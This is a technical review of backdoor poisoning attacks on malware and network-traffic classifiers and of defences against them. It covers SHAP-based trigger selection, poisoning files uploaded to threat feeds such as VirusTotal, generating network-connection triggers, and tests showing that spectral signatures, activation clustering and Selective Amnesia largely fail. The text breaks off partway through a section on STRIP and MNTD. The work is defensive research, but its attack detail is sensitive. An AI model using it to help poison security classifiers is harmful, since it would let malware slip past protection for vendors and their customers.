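# Removing backdoors from malware and network-traffic classifiers without trusted clean data or a fixed model type

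## How security classifiers are trained and how a backdoor gets in

A security classifier is a machine-learning model that classifies files or network traffic as malicious or benign. Antivirus vendors install these models on customers' computers to stop harmful programs before they start, and network operators apply them to traffic records to find infected machines. The models learn from labelled examples, many of which come from outside the organisation that trains them. Anyone who can add altered examples to the training data may be able to give the model a backdoor, which makes it return the answer the attacker wants when an input contains a pattern the attacker chose. On other inputs, the model behaves normally. Researchers designed most backdoor-removal methods for image models, but security data differ from images in how they are converted to numbers, how they are labelled and how much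 effort it takes to check them.

### From a file to a row of numbers

Most of the malware classifiers in this literature rely on static analysis, which reads a file's properties without running it. Dynamic analysis instead runs the program in a virtual machine and records its behaviour. The standard public example of static analysis data is EMBER (Anderson and Roth, 2018), a dataset built from 1.1 million Windows executables. Its code collects eight groups of properties from each file. Five come from parsing the file and cover general facts such as its size and whether it has a digital signature, header fields such as the linker version, the functions it imports from Windows libraries, the functions it exports, and the size and randomness of its sections. The other three are a count of each byte value, a histogram that pairs byte values with local randomness, and statistics on the file's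 readable text, including the number of web addresses.

The code uses a hashing trick to turn function names into numbers. A hash function assigns each pair of library and function to one of 1,024 slots, and the file's imports become a pattern across those slots. The original version represented each file as 2,351 numbers. The second version added features about the file's internal directories, which raised the count to 2,381, according to *Machine Learning for Detecting Malware in PE Files* (2022).

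Network traffic is converted into the same tabular form in a different way. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) uses the task of detecting the Neris botnet in CTU-13, a public dataset of botnet and normal traffic. A monitoring tool, Zeek, converts captured packets into a log of connections, with addresses, ports, protocol, duration and the volume sent in each direction. The researchers then group the log by time window (30 seconds, for example), internal address and destination port. For each group, they count connections by protocol and state, count distinct outside addresses, and compute the total, smallest and largest traffic volumes. Each group becomes a row of about 1,100 numbers.

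CTU-13 comes with labels, but someone has to decide whether each file is malicious. Anderson and Roth point out that even a trained analyst can take a long time to judge a single program, so they relied on agreement among antivirus scanners instead. They used VirusTotal, a service that runs each submitted file through many vendors' scanners. A file entered EMBER as benign if no vendor flagged it and as malicious if more than 40 did. This rule leaves out the doubtful cases, and Anderson and Roth themselves call the dataset relatively easy.

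Tables like these suit ensembles of decision trees. A decision tree classifies a row through a series of threshold questions, such as whether the file is larger than a given size. Gradient boosting builds many small trees in sequence, fitting each new one to the errors left by the earlier ones. Anderson and Roth trained a gradient-boosted model in three hours with the LightGBM library, using 100 trees and default settings. They also trained MalConv, a neural network that reads the raw bytes of a file, for ten days on two graphics processors. At a false alarm rate below 0.1%, the trees caught just under 93% of the malware and the network caught 92.2%. That comparison dates from 2018 and involved one network, so it does not settle which kind of model is better today, but it explains why a small model that trains quickly became the benchmark. Severi and colleagues count both tree ensembles and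 neural networks as state of the art in many security applications. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) still used a classifier trained on EMBER's 2018 files for its experiments, although a successor dataset, *EMBER2024* (2025), extends the collection beyond Windows executables.

### Why the data come from outside

A vendor needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled samples to train a malware classifier, according to *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020). Harmless software is especially hard to collect because it includes custom programs, many versions of popular ones, and the output of many different compilers. No company writes or owns all of that, so vendors buy samples from threat feeds, which are platforms where anyone can upload a file and a pool of antivirus engines labels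 it. Vendors may add a small set of files that their own staff have vetted, but they lack the specialists and tools to vet every file. Network-traffic classifiers are trained on samples from monitored networks, so an attacker who can send traffic across such a network can also add samples to the training data.

Classifiers are also retrained over time, because software and malware change and a model trained on last year's files can become less accurate. EMBER records the month in which each file first appeared and reserves the last two months of 2017 for testing, partly so that researchers can measure this decline. When Anderson and Roth ran an older public classifier from Adobe on their test files, it flagged 53% of the harmless ones, though they could not tell whether the cause was old training data or a skewed original sample. Each time a vendor retrains, it collects new outside samples,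 which gives an attacker another chance to insert a backdoor.

Somebody has tampered with such a feed in practice. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes how researchers at McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Many samples had arrived on VirusTotal within a short time, all with the same compile time and code that was 74 to 98% similar. An unknown person had fed one original file through metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code, and uploaded the variants. Several vendors began to classify the variants as that ransomware family, although most of the variants would not run.

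MITRE treats this as poisoning of the data that detection models learn from. The evidence that it affected any model is thin. MITRE's entry cites no published report, a copy in the AI Vulnerability Database, AVID (2023), adds no evidence, and neither record documents a change in any model's behaviour. The attack was also not a backdoor, because the uploads carried no hidden pattern for later use. The case does show that an outsider can add a batch of manufactured files to a shared feed and that vendors will label them accordingly.

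### Backdoors, triggers and clean labels

A backdoor's trigger is the pattern that activates it. In security data, this is a set of specific feature values, such as a certain linker version combined with a certain file size. A poisoned sample is a training sample to which the attacker has added the trigger, and the poisoning rate is the share of training samples that are poisoned. At a 1% rate, 6,000 of EMBER's 600,000 labelled training files would be poisoned. The shortened 2025 conference version of *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues) reports 714 poisoned rows in CTU-13 at a rate of 0.5%, which implies a training set of roughly 143,000 rows.

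To backdoor a malware classifier, an attacker changes a harmless program so that its features show the trigger values while the program still works, then uploads it to a threat feed. Antivirus engines correctly find nothing wrong, so the file is labeled benign. A vendor collects it along with millions of others and trains on them. With enough such files in the data, the model learns to treat the trigger values as strong evidence that a file is benign. The attacker then builds the same values into real malware and releases it.

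Severi and colleagues explained in their 2020 paper why a small number of samples can be enough. The poisoned samples form a dense patch in the part of the feature space where the trigger values lie, and training moves the boundary between the classes to accommodate that patch. The pull is strongest where few ordinary samples lie nearby, or where the model had little confidence to begin with. If F is a model trained on clean data and F<sub>b</sub> the backdoored one, with 0 for benign and 1 for malicious, the attacker's ideal is

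- F<sub>b</sub>(x) = F(x) for every ordinary input x, and
- F<sub>b</sub>(x′) = 0 for every malicious input x′ that carries the trigger.

A backdoor is hard to notice because the classifier treats ordinary inputs as a clean model would, so tests on clean data return the usual scores. Backdoors differ from evasion, in which the attacker leaves training alone and modifies a file until a finished model misjudges it. A backdoor takes more work at the start, but the attacker can then use a single trigger to get many different pieces of malware past the classifier.

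This is a clean-label attack because the samples keep their true labels. MITRE's *Poison Training Data* defines poisoning to include attacks with and without changed labels, and many early backdoors in image models changed them. On a threat feed, antivirus engines assign the labels, so an attacker who wants a file labeled benign has to start from a benign file.

### Measuring attacks and defences

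Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of malicious test samples that a clean model catches but the poisoned model calls benign once the trigger is added. For example, if a clean model catches 95 of 100 malicious files and the poisoned model calls 76 of those 95 benign with the trigger added, the ASR is 76 divided by 95, or 80%. The five files that the clean model missed are excluded because they evaded detection without a backdoor. The 2025 conference text by Severi and colleagues defines ASR more loosely, as the percentage of originally malicious test points that the model takes for benign, which could include those five. Its results for the defended tree model match those in the 2024 version, so the difference is probably only in wording.

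The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign samples that the model calls malicious. Even a low FPR matters because harmless files vastly outnumber harmful ones on most computers. Over a million harmless files, a model raises 1,000 false alarms at an FPR of 0.1% and 10,000 at 1%. Each one can interrupt a customer's work and require prompt investigation. Vendors can catch more malware by lowering the score above which the model flags a file, but this also raises the FPR. Anderson and Roth's baseline model for EMBER caught about 93% of malware at an FPR below 0.1%, and more than 98% at an FPR of up to 1%.

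The F1 score combines two other quantities. Precision is the share of flagged samples that really are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious samples that the model flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the clean model above catches 95 of 100 malicious files and also flags 19 harmless ones, its precision is 95/114, or 83%, its recall is 95%, and its F1 is 89%. Researchers testing backdoor removal compute F1 and FPR on clean test data, so these two figures measure how much a defence worsens ordinary detection, while ASR measures whether the backdoor still works.

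### What general defences take for granted

Defences from image research rely on assumptions that are easy to meet for images. Four of these assumptions cause problems in security work, though no single defence needs all four.

Many methods require a clean reference set, meaning samples verified as free of poison. Organisations can pay crowdworkers to check images, but Severi and colleagues argue in the 2024 paper that checking files and traffic takes domain experts and potentially complex analysis. Even a set equal to 5% of the training data would mean some 30,000 files in EMBER, or about 7,000 rows in CTU-13. Vendors can afford to keep small vetted collections, but their usefulness depends on whether they are large enough for a defence to work and whether they resemble the rest of the training data.

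Defences also commonly require the classifier to be a neural network. Several well-known ones look for poisoned samples in the activations of the network's inner layers, and others repair the model by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on selected data. A gradient-boosted ensemble has no inner layers, and Severi and colleagues note that fine-tuning is not well defined for such models. A vendor that runs LightGBM would have to replace its classifier to use these defences.

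Some methods also need many classes, because they look for one that inputs reach suspiciously easily compared with the others and conclude that an attacker has targeted it. A classifier with only two classes, malicious and benign, has too few for this comparison. Finding the target class would also tell the defender little, because an attacker who wants to hide malware always aims for benign. Using these methods would require labelling the training data more finely, such as by malware family, which brings back the cost of expert labour.

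The remaining assumption is that some lost accuracy or extra false alarms are tolerable. Certified defences prove mathematically that a limited number of poisoned samples cannot change a prediction, but the guarantee weakens performance. Severi and colleagues rule them out because a security model with too many false positives never reaches customers.

### What the attacker knows and controls

The work on security data assumes a fairly capable attacker with narrow access. The attacker knows which features the model uses and can estimate feature importance, meaning how much each feature affects the model's decisions, by querying a version of the model or training a substitute. The attacker can add a small number of samples to the training set but does not label them or run the training. In much of the image literature, by contrast, a common scenario has the victim outsource training to the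 attacker. Severi and colleagues (2020) considered this unrealistic for security companies, which prefer to control their own training software. They also tested weaker attackers, who saw only part of the training data, did not know the model type, or could make only feature changes that kept the program working.

An attacker may not know which features a classifier uses. EMBER's feature code is public, but commercial vendors can keep theirs secret, and Anderson and Roth mention an earlier academic detector whose developers withheld some features under a non-disclosure agreement. Assuming that the attacker does know them is the cautious choice, because a defence that works against an informed attacker should also work against a less informed one.

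The assumption about labels, by contrast, helps the defender. If attackers cannot change labels and want malware to pass as benign, every poisoned sample must be in the training data labelled benign. The defender can then search only that data and treat the samples labelled malicious as clean. The VirusTotal episode is a reason for some caution, because the uploader did not assign any labels, yet the files, most of which could not run, were still labelled as a ransomware family.

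## 2021 to 2023: the attacks that defences are tested against

Researchers have tested most backdoor defences for security classifiers against three attacks that appeared between 2021 and 2023. All three are clean-label attacks. They differ mainly in how much the trigger stands out from ordinary data, and that determines what a defender can look for.

### Triggers in influential features

The earliest attack, by Severi and colleagues, targets malware classifiers. Their 2020 paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2021. A trigger is useful only if it sits in features that influence the model's decisions. To find these features, the researchers used SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which divides a model's score for one sample among the sample's features. Features that pushed the score towards malicious get positive numbers, and those that pushed it towards benign get negative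 ones. Adding up the absolute values of these numbers over many samples shows how important each feature is to the model as a whole.

The attacker must also choose a value for each feature, and the researchers compared two ways to do this. The independent strategy picks each value separately, taking either the rarest values in the data or values that carry little evidence for either class. Few ordinary files lie near the resulting combination, so the trigger is strong. However, after only three or four features, no real file has the same combination.

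The combined strategy adds a value to the trigger only if some real benign files contain it together with all the values already chosen. The trigger therefore matches hundreds or thousands of benign files, even when it covers 32 features. This makes it much harder to spot, but the poisoned files must outweigh more ordinary data to influence the classifier.

The table gives the ASR against a LightGBM model on EMBER when the trigger covers 8 of the 2,351 features. Severi and colleagues report the poisoned model's accuracy on triggered malware, so the ASR is 100% minus that accuracy.

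| Poisoning rate | Independent, rare values | Independent, weak-evidence values | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% (1,500 files) | 68% | 69% | 50% |
| 0.5% (3,000 files) | 79% | 90% | 63% |
| 1% (6,000 files) | 85% | 97% | 76% |
| 2% (12,000 files) | 98% | over 99% | 82% |

The combined strategy trailed at every rate but caught up when the trigger was larger. With a 16-feature trigger, all three versions exceeded 95% at the lowest rate. Accuracy on clean test files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average.

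Against the neural network, with 16 features and 1% poisoning, the combined strategy reached 89% and the independent ones 63 to 66%. At 2% poisoning, the independent triggers fell to 46 to 49%. The combined trigger is therefore weaker than the independent ones against trees, but not against every model. A clean network also often classified benign files as malicious once they carried an independent trigger. Such files are suspicious to a defender, because their benign label disagrees with what a model trained without them would predict.

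### Why file formats limit the attacker

These results assume that the attacker can set any feature to any value that occurs in the data. Real files allow fewer changes. Most EMBER features come from hashing, and finding a file edit that changes a chosen hash slot is extremely difficult, which leaves 35 features that an attacker can edit directly. Some of these depend on one another. For example, adding a writable section to a program also raises its total number of sections. After removing such conflicts, Severi and colleagues had 17 features, including the file size, the timestamp, the linker version and the number of web addresses in the text.

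Even these features are hard to control fully, since an attacker can enlarge a file but not easily shrink it. The researchers tried to put the trigger for the tree model into 100 harmless files and failed for 25, mostly because those files were already larger than the file size the trigger required. All the harmless files that were successfully given a trigger still behaved harmlessly in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. Only 61 to 66% of the malware given a trigger still behaved maliciously. The triggers did not cause all of that loss, because 7 of the 100 original malware samples had shown no malicious behaviour either.

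Restricting the attack to 17 features weakens it considerably. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on newer data, keeping the trigger features fixed and changing only their values. The team trained LightGBM on a fifth of the labelled files in the 2018 edition of EMBER and on a fifth of the 64-bit Windows programs in EMBER2024, and averaged three runs. All the figures below are for 1% poisoning with triggers that use only editable features, 17 in the EMBER tests and 19 in EMBER2024.

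| Test | Independent, rare values | Independent, weak-evidence values | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER, 2020 paper | 41% | 44% | 17% |
| EMBER 2018, 2026 paper | 78% | 70% | 47% |
| EMBER2024, 2026 paper | 16% | 15% | 7% |
| EMBER 2018, 2026 paper, with poison in benign files that resemble malware | 98% | 99% | 87% |

The combined strategy comes last in every row, which supports the original finding for tree models, but the absolute figures are much less stable. On EMBER2024, the attack barely worked when the poisoned files were chosen at random, yet its success rate exceeded 99% for both independent versions when Utomo and colleagues poisoned benign files that resemble malware. A defence that performs well against randomly placed poison may therefore have been tested against a weak attack. The 2026 experiments changed only feature values and did not build working programs, so they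 also leave out the failures that Severi and colleagues saw with real files.

Attacks can still work when the attacker has less information. Severi and colleagues computed a trigger on a substitute neural network, with no limit on editable features, and it had an ASR of about 82% against LightGBM at 1% poisoning. Their weakest attacker, who had a substitute model, a fifth of the training data, 17 editable features and the combined strategy, reached about 11% at 1% poisoning and 40% at 4%.

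### Triggers made of network connections

Network traffic constrains an attacker in other ways. Each row in a traffic dataset summarises many connections, so the attacker cannot edit it directly and has to send real connections whose totals produce the desired values. The attacker can add traffic to a time window but cannot remove what is already there. The features also depend on one another. Certain protocols use certain ports, and a connection with more packets usually carries more bytes.

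*Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues, ACSAC 2023) presents an attack designed for these conditions. The trigger is a run of connections that gives a row particular values in eight influential features. To rank the features, the paper tests SHAP, which requires many queries to the victim's model, and two simpler measures from a decision tree that the attacker trains on their own small dataset. One of these, entropy, measures how well a feature separates malicious from benign traffic. Entropy worked best on average on the Neris botnet in CTU-13, so the attacker does not need access to the victim's model to choose features.

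In the basic form, called the full trigger, the attacker copies a continuous run of connections from real malicious traffic. This keeps the order and timing realistic, but it includes connections that don't affect the eight features and may look out of place in benign traffic. A reduced version leaves out these unnecessary connections. The generated trigger goes further by using a statistical model of how the log fields depend on one another. It keeps the fields that determine the eight features, because they carry the backdoor, and fills in the others with values typical of benign traffic.

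Against gradient-boosted trees, the attack reached an ASR of up to 70% with 0.1% of the training rows poisoned, and 95% with 1% poisoned and entropy ranking. All three versions of the trigger exceeded 80% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. The attack was less effective against the neural network, where the full trigger reached about 70% and the reduced one about 40%. The generated trigger exceeded 70% with fewer connections than either, so in this test the attacker did not have to weaken the attack to conceal it. Average F1 on clean data fell by less than 0.04.

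The generated trigger also changed the overall traffic distribution the least. For every version, the poisoned training data were closer to the clean training data than the original benign test traffic was to the benign training traffic. A defender who only compares overall traffic statistics would probably mistake the poison for ordinary drift.

The results depend heavily on how the classifier represents traffic. When Severi and colleagues replaced the hand-built totals with features that a neural network learned by compressing blocks of 100 connections, the ASR fell to 7% at 1% poisoning and reached 63% only at 10% poisoning. They acknowledged that the generated trigger could require connections that are impossible under TCP, the protocol that most internet connections use, and left the problem to later work.

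### Protecting one family of malware

Both attacks described so far aim for a trigger that gets any malware past the classifier. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) reasoned that malware authors have little incentive to protect anyone's programs but their own. Their attack, *Jigsaw Puzzle*, published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2023, searches for a trigger that works only in combination with the traits that one author's programs share. The classifier should still detect other malware that carries the same trigger.

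The test used 149,534 Android apps from 2015 and 2016, of which 14,775 were malware from 400 families. The classifier was a neural network with 10,000 features, and the poisoning rate was 0.1%, or about 100 apps. Across ten randomly chosen families, the attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 74 to 98% for the protected family and from 9 to 66% for all other malware. The two rates were 93% and 9% for the Leadbolt family, but 92% and 66% for Cussul. Cussul apps closely resemble other malware, so a trigger that works for them also works for many others. The backdoored model's F1 on clean data stayed between 0.923 and 0.928, compared with 0.926 for a clean model.

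The attack also worked in functioning apps, not just on feature values. Yang and colleagues inserted pieces of code taken from benign apps, which could produce 2,171 of the 10,000 features. The ASR was between 79 and 93% for the three families they tested. It was also at least 88% for these families when two thirds of the family's apps were already in the training data, labelled malicious. All these experiments used one type of model and older Android apps, with training and test apps from the same period, so they do not show how long such a backdoor keeps working as software changes.

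A selective backdoor's trigger works on only one malware family out of hundreds, so a defender who adds a suspected trigger to a random collection of malware may see little effect and conclude that the model is clean. In the same paper, the attack evaded four existing detection methods.

### When the trigger works without the poison

A trigger can make a model classify malware as benign for two reasons. The model may have learned the trigger from poisoned samples, which is a backdoor. Or the trigger's values may be such strong evidence of a benign file that they would also fool a model trained on clean data, which is evasion.

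*Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) gives an idea of the size of the effect in image classifiers. It applied the same kind of trigger to images and tested them on a clean classifier and on one with 1% poisoned training data. The clean classifier gave the attacker's chosen answer for 41 to 76% of the images, depending on which network had generated the triggers, and the poisoned one did so for 82 to 97%. On average, poisoning raised the success rate from 55% to 90%, so more than half of the apparent success did not depend on poisoning.

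Malware triggers can have the same problem, especially if they consist of features typical of benign software. As a baseline for Jigsaw Puzzle, Yang and colleagues used the features most strongly associated with benign apps as a trigger for all malware, and measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.98%. Adding those features to malware would probably fool many clean models too, so the figure may overstate the effect of the poisoning.

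ASR calculations often hide this. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, defines ASR as the share of triggered inputs that activate the backdoor in a poisoned model, with no reference to a clean one. The three attack papers do leave out malware that a clean model already misses, but they check the file before the attacker adds the trigger. Malware that a clean model catches in its original form but misses with the trigger therefore still counts as a success for the backdoor. Utomo and colleagues give a stricter definition that counts only triggered malware that the clean model detects.

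A trigger can make even a clean model miss malware, so a defence should be judged against the clean model's result on the same triggered files. Suppose a clean model catches 100 malicious files but misses 30 of them once they carry the trigger, while the poisoned model misses 90. A defence that removes every poisoned sample will still leave an attack success rate (ASR) of 30%, and a reader who expects zero will think that it failed. If the defended model does no worse than the clean one, the backdoor is gone and the remaining errors call for protection against evasion. If it does much better, the defence may have made the model more likely to flag files in general, and its false positive rate (FPR) needs checking.

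### Regularities that a defender can use

In their 2024 defence paper, Severi and colleagues argue that the limits on attackers in security work also help the defender. Poisoned samples are in the benign class, which halves the search in EMBER to 300,000 files, although benign software is so varied that unusual files are common in that class. The trigger also tends to use influential features. In the 2023 traffic experiments, triggers in randomly chosen features gave inconsistent results and did worse on average. A defender can therefore examine a small subset of features instead of thousands, but this is less safe against Jigsaw Puzzle, which does not restrict its trigger to the most important features.

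Poisoned samples are also few, usually between 0.1% and 2% of the training data in these experiments, so a defender can discard a small suspicious group without losing much data. They all carry the same trigger, so even files that otherwise have nothing in common will form a dense group when a defender compares them on the trigger features alone. The combined strategy makes that group harder to distinguish by placing it among genuine benign files with the same values. The generated traffic trigger disguises only the other fields, so its rows still lie close together in the influential features.

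## Removal methods built for image models, tried on security data

Poisoned samples have similar trigger features, but a defender does not know which features those are. Defences from image research avoid this problem by examining a neural network's hidden layers. Each hidden layer turns a sample into a list of numbers called activations, and the last hidden layer mostly keeps the information that matters for the verdict. A backdoored network reacts to the trigger, so samples that carry it should have similar activations even if the original files or traffic differ.

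In their 2020 paper, Severi and colleagues applied these methods to the most important input features of EMBER, because a tree model has no hidden layers. For their 2025 conference paper, they ran four published methods on a small neural network trained on CTU-13 and poisoned with their own traffic attack.

### Spectral signatures and SPECTRE

Spectral signatures, which Tran, Li and Madry published in 2018, ranks training samples by how far they lie along one direction. The defender trains a network on the suspect data and records the activations of every sample in a class. After subtracting the class average μ, the defender computes a singular value decomposition, a matrix factorisation that gives the direction v along which the samples spread most. A sample with activations h gets the outlier score

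((h − μ) · v)²

The defender then discards the samples with the highest scores and retrains the network.

This works if the poison causes most of the spread. If poisoned samples make up a share ε of the class and the backdoor shifts their activations by a distance Δ, they add ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along that shift. At ε = 10%, a shift of 3.3 standard deviations of the clean samples doubles the variance. At 0.5%, the shift must be about 14 standard deviations. If the clean samples vary more in some other direction, v points there instead and the scores depend little on the backdoor.

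SPECTRE (Hayase and colleagues, 2021) tries to remove this natural variation first. It estimates the average and covariance of the clean samples with robust statistics, which limit the influence of a few extreme values. It then whitens the data, rescaling them so that the clean samples vary equally in every direction. Any unusually large spread that remains in some direction should then come from the poison.

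Both methods require the defender to decide how many samples to discard. In *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023) criticise methods based on singular value decomposition for assuming a known upper limit on the share of poisoned samples, which a vendor rarely has.

The table shows how many poisoned rows each method caught on CTU-13, averaged over five trials. A dash means SPECTRE failed to finish in at least four of the five. The "random" columns show how many poisoned rows a random draw from the whole training set of about 143,000 rows would catch. A draw of 1,000 rows would contain about 5 at 0.5% poisoning (1,000 × 714/143,000) and about 50 at 5% (1,000 × 7,152/143,000).

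| Rows removed | Spectral, 0.5% (714 poisons) | SPECTRE, 0.5% | Random, 0.5% | Spectral, 5% (7,152 poisons) | SPECTRE, 5% | Random, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1 | 13.0 | 16.0 | 10 |
| 400 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2 | 21.2 | 32.0 | 20 |
| 600 | 2.8 | – | 3 | 31.4 | – | 30 |
| 800 | 4.0 | – | 4 | 43.0 | – | 40 |
| 1,000 | 4.8 | – | 5 | 54.4 | – | 50 |

Spectral signatures did no better than chance. The averages of 4.8 and 54.4 had standard deviations across trials of 3.0 and 5.9, so the small lead at 5% poisoning could easily be noise. SPECTRE beat a random draw at 5% poisoning, but 368 of the 400 rows it removed were harmless, and more than 7,100 poisoned rows stayed in the data.

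Removing 1,000 rows was reasonable at a 0.5% poisoning rate, since that is 1.4 times the number of poisoned rows. At 5%, even a perfect method would have left more than 6,000 poisoned rows, so that test shows only whether the method gave poisoned rows the highest scores.

### Activation clustering

Activation clustering (Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses k-means to split each class into two clusters, based on the samples' activations in the last hidden layer. K-means places a centre for each cluster so that samples lie as close as possible to their nearest centre. According to Guo and colleagues, clean samples should form a single group, which k-means will cut into two halves of similar size. If one cluster is much smaller than the other, the defender discards it as poisoned.

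The rule has two weaknesses that matter for security data. K-means works poorly when clusters differ greatly in size, so a small share of poisoned samples may not get its own cluster. Chen and colleagues also designed the method for attacks that change labels. A dog labelled as a cat differs from real cats in much more than the trigger. If an attacker adds a trigger to a harmless program and keeps its correct label, the program still looks like other harmless programs.

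On CTU-13, Severi and colleagues ran activation clustering at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, with triggers chosen by SHAP and by entropy. It never found the poison. Each time it flagged a cluster of 20 to 100 rows, although even the lowest rate means about 143 poisoned rows. The clusters were very unequal in size, which the method treats as a sign of poisoning, but the small one was the wrong group. A few rows with extreme traffic volumes could explain this, because k-means can greatly reduce the total distance by giving distant rows their own centre.

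### The same ideas on 32 malware features

In Severi and colleagues' 2020 tests on EMBER, the attacker poisoned 6,000 benign files, 1% of the training data, with triggers limited to the 17 features that are easy to edit. The researchers assumed that the defender had a small set of trusted files and knew that the attacker would use influential features. They reduced each benign file to its 32 most important features and tested three removal methods on the reduced data.

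The adapted spectral signatures method computed the singular value decomposition directly on the 32 features and removed the 15% of benign files with the highest scores.

The next method replaced k-means with HDBSCAN, which finds regions where many samples lie close together and does not require the number of clusters to be set in advance. Each cluster had to contain at least 3,000 files. The researchers computed a silhouette score for each file, which compares its distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. They removed files with a probability that depended on this score. They expected the poisoned files to form a tight cluster.

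Isolation forest looks for anomalies by building many random trees, each of which repeatedly splits the files at a random threshold on a random feature. A file that ends up alone after few splits counts as an anomaly. The researchers used the default settings.

The table gives results for the LightGBM model. The random column shows how many poisoned files the defender would catch by removing the same number of benign files at random.

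| Trigger values | Method | Benign files removed | Poisoned files caught | Random | ASR before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, rare | HDBSCAN | 102,251 | 3,825 | 2,045 | 41% → 26% |
| | Spectral signatures | 45,000 | 962 | 900 | 41% → 29% |
| | Isolation forest | 11,184 | 6,000 | 224 | 41% → 1% |
| Independent, weak evidence | HDBSCAN | 93,430 | 3,372 | 1,869 | 44% → 29% |
| | Spectral signatures | 44,999 | 961 | 900 | 44% → 33% |
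| | Isolation forest | 11,480 | 6,000 | 230 | 44% → 1% |
| Combined | HDBSCAN | 115,282 | 1,607 | 2,306 | 17% → 16% |
| | Spectral signatures | 45,000 | 328 | 900 | 17% → 21% |
| | Isolation forest | 8,927 | 204 | 179 | 17% → 16% |

Spectral signatures again caught about as many poisoned files as a random draw, and fewer against the combined trigger. HDBSCAN caught more than half of the files poisoned with the independent triggers, but it also discarded about a third of all benign files. For the neural network with the rare-value trigger, it discarded 137,597 files, nearly half of the benign data, and the attack success rate rose from 59% to 65%.

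Isolation forest was the exception, catching all 6,000 poisoned files for both independent triggers, against the trees and against the network. The table shows it removing 4 to 5% of the benign files, but the true share was probably lower because the table's counts seem to include poisoned files. The spectral method's count was almost exactly 45,000 in every test, or 15% of the 300,000 benign files, however many poisoned files it caught. If the counts do include poisoned files, isolation forest removed only about 5,200 clean files in the first test.

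Isolation forest depended on the reduction to 32 features. On the full feature set, it found about 1% of the poisoned Windows files, none of the poisoned Android apps and 12.5% of the poisoned PDF files. It also failed against the combined strategy, whose values occur together in many real files. Random splits quickly isolate a file with rare values, but take longer when thousands of other files share its combination of values.

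The ASR figures are harder to interpret than the counts. Against the neural network, the combined trigger's ASR fell from 15% to 3% after spectral filtering, although the filter removed only 904 poisoned files and left more than 5,000. The network might have become more likely to flag any file as malicious, since it had lost 15% of its benign examples and none of its malicious ones. The researchers did not report the defended models' FPR, which would show whether this happened.

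### Selective Amnesia

Selective Amnesia repairs a trained network and does not look for poisoned samples at all. Zhu, Tang and colleagues introduced it in 2023. (The 2024 version of the defence paper by Severi and colleagues in one place cites a different work of the same name.) The method relies on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose what it has learned when it trains on something that conflicts with it. The defender proceeds as follows:

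1. Fine-tune the backdoored network on samples with randomly assigned wrong labels until it can no longer do its original task. The association between the trigger and the attacker's answer should disappear as well.
2. Fine-tune the network on clean samples with correct labels until its accuracy returns. These samples contain no trigger, so the network has no reason to learn the backdoor again.

Zhu and colleagues' method trains a network on wrong labels to erase a backdoor. Severi and colleagues tested it only on the neural network for CTU-13, because tree models cannot be fine-tuned. They had to write their own version, because Zhu and colleagues had designed the original for image tasks with many classes. With two classes, the only wrong label is the opposite one, so the training teaches the network to swap its answers. This may erase less than training on random labels across many classes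 would.

The method did not stop the attack with a clean set equal to 1% of the training data, about 1,400 rows. With 5%, or about 7,000 rows that analysts would have to verify, the ASR fell from about 0.65 to 0.30. Severi and colleagues found that a 10% set worked better but still left part of the backdoor in place.

The remaining 30% may overstate the damage because some traffic triggers also fool a clean neural network, and the test compared the repaired network only with the backdoored one.

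### Neural Cleanse and certified defences

Neural Cleanse (Wang and colleagues, 2019) searches for the trigger. For each class, it looks for the smallest change that makes inputs from all the other classes fall into that class. The class the attacker targeted should need an unusually small change, but a defender cannot judge what is unusual with only two classes. It may also be easier to make malware look benign than the reverse, even without a backdoor.

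Deep Partition Aggregation (Levine and Feizi, 2021) is a certified defence that divides the training data into many parts, trains a separate model on each and takes a majority vote. Each poisoned sample is in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If the leading class is ahead by more than twice as many votes as there are poisoned samples, the attacker cannot have changed the result.

The guarantee covers too few samples for the attacks in this literature. Severi and colleagues point out that with CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, split into 250 parts, the method could guarantee half of the predictions against only nine added or deleted samples. The traffic attack adds 714 at a 0.5% poisoning rate. To guarantee any verdict against that many, a defender would need at least 1,429 models with the same output, each trained on only about 100 of the 143,000 rows. Malicious samples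 are often scarce, so some models would be trained on hardly any.

Randomised smoothing, another certified method, adds noise to the training data to mask the attacker's changes. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020) certified 36% of a set of handwritten digits against changes to two pixels per image. These figures describe the worst case, and a model can resist a particular attack beyond its guarantee, but the extra false positives would still put vendors off.

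### STRIP and MNTD against a selective backdoor

In experiments on Android malware, Yang and colleagues tested whether Jigsaw Puzzle, their selective backdoor, would escape four defences built for image models. Three of the defences, Neural Cleanse, STRIP and MNTD, only detect a backdoor or a trigger, while activation clustering also identifies which training samples to remove. The researchers report that activation clustering and Neural Cleanse did not work against their attack. They examined STRIP and MNTD more closely.

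The first experiment used a baseline attack with a universal trigger, which protects any malware, to test whether a defence works on this kind of data at all. Performance was measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the detector scores a random backdoored case higher than a random clean one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

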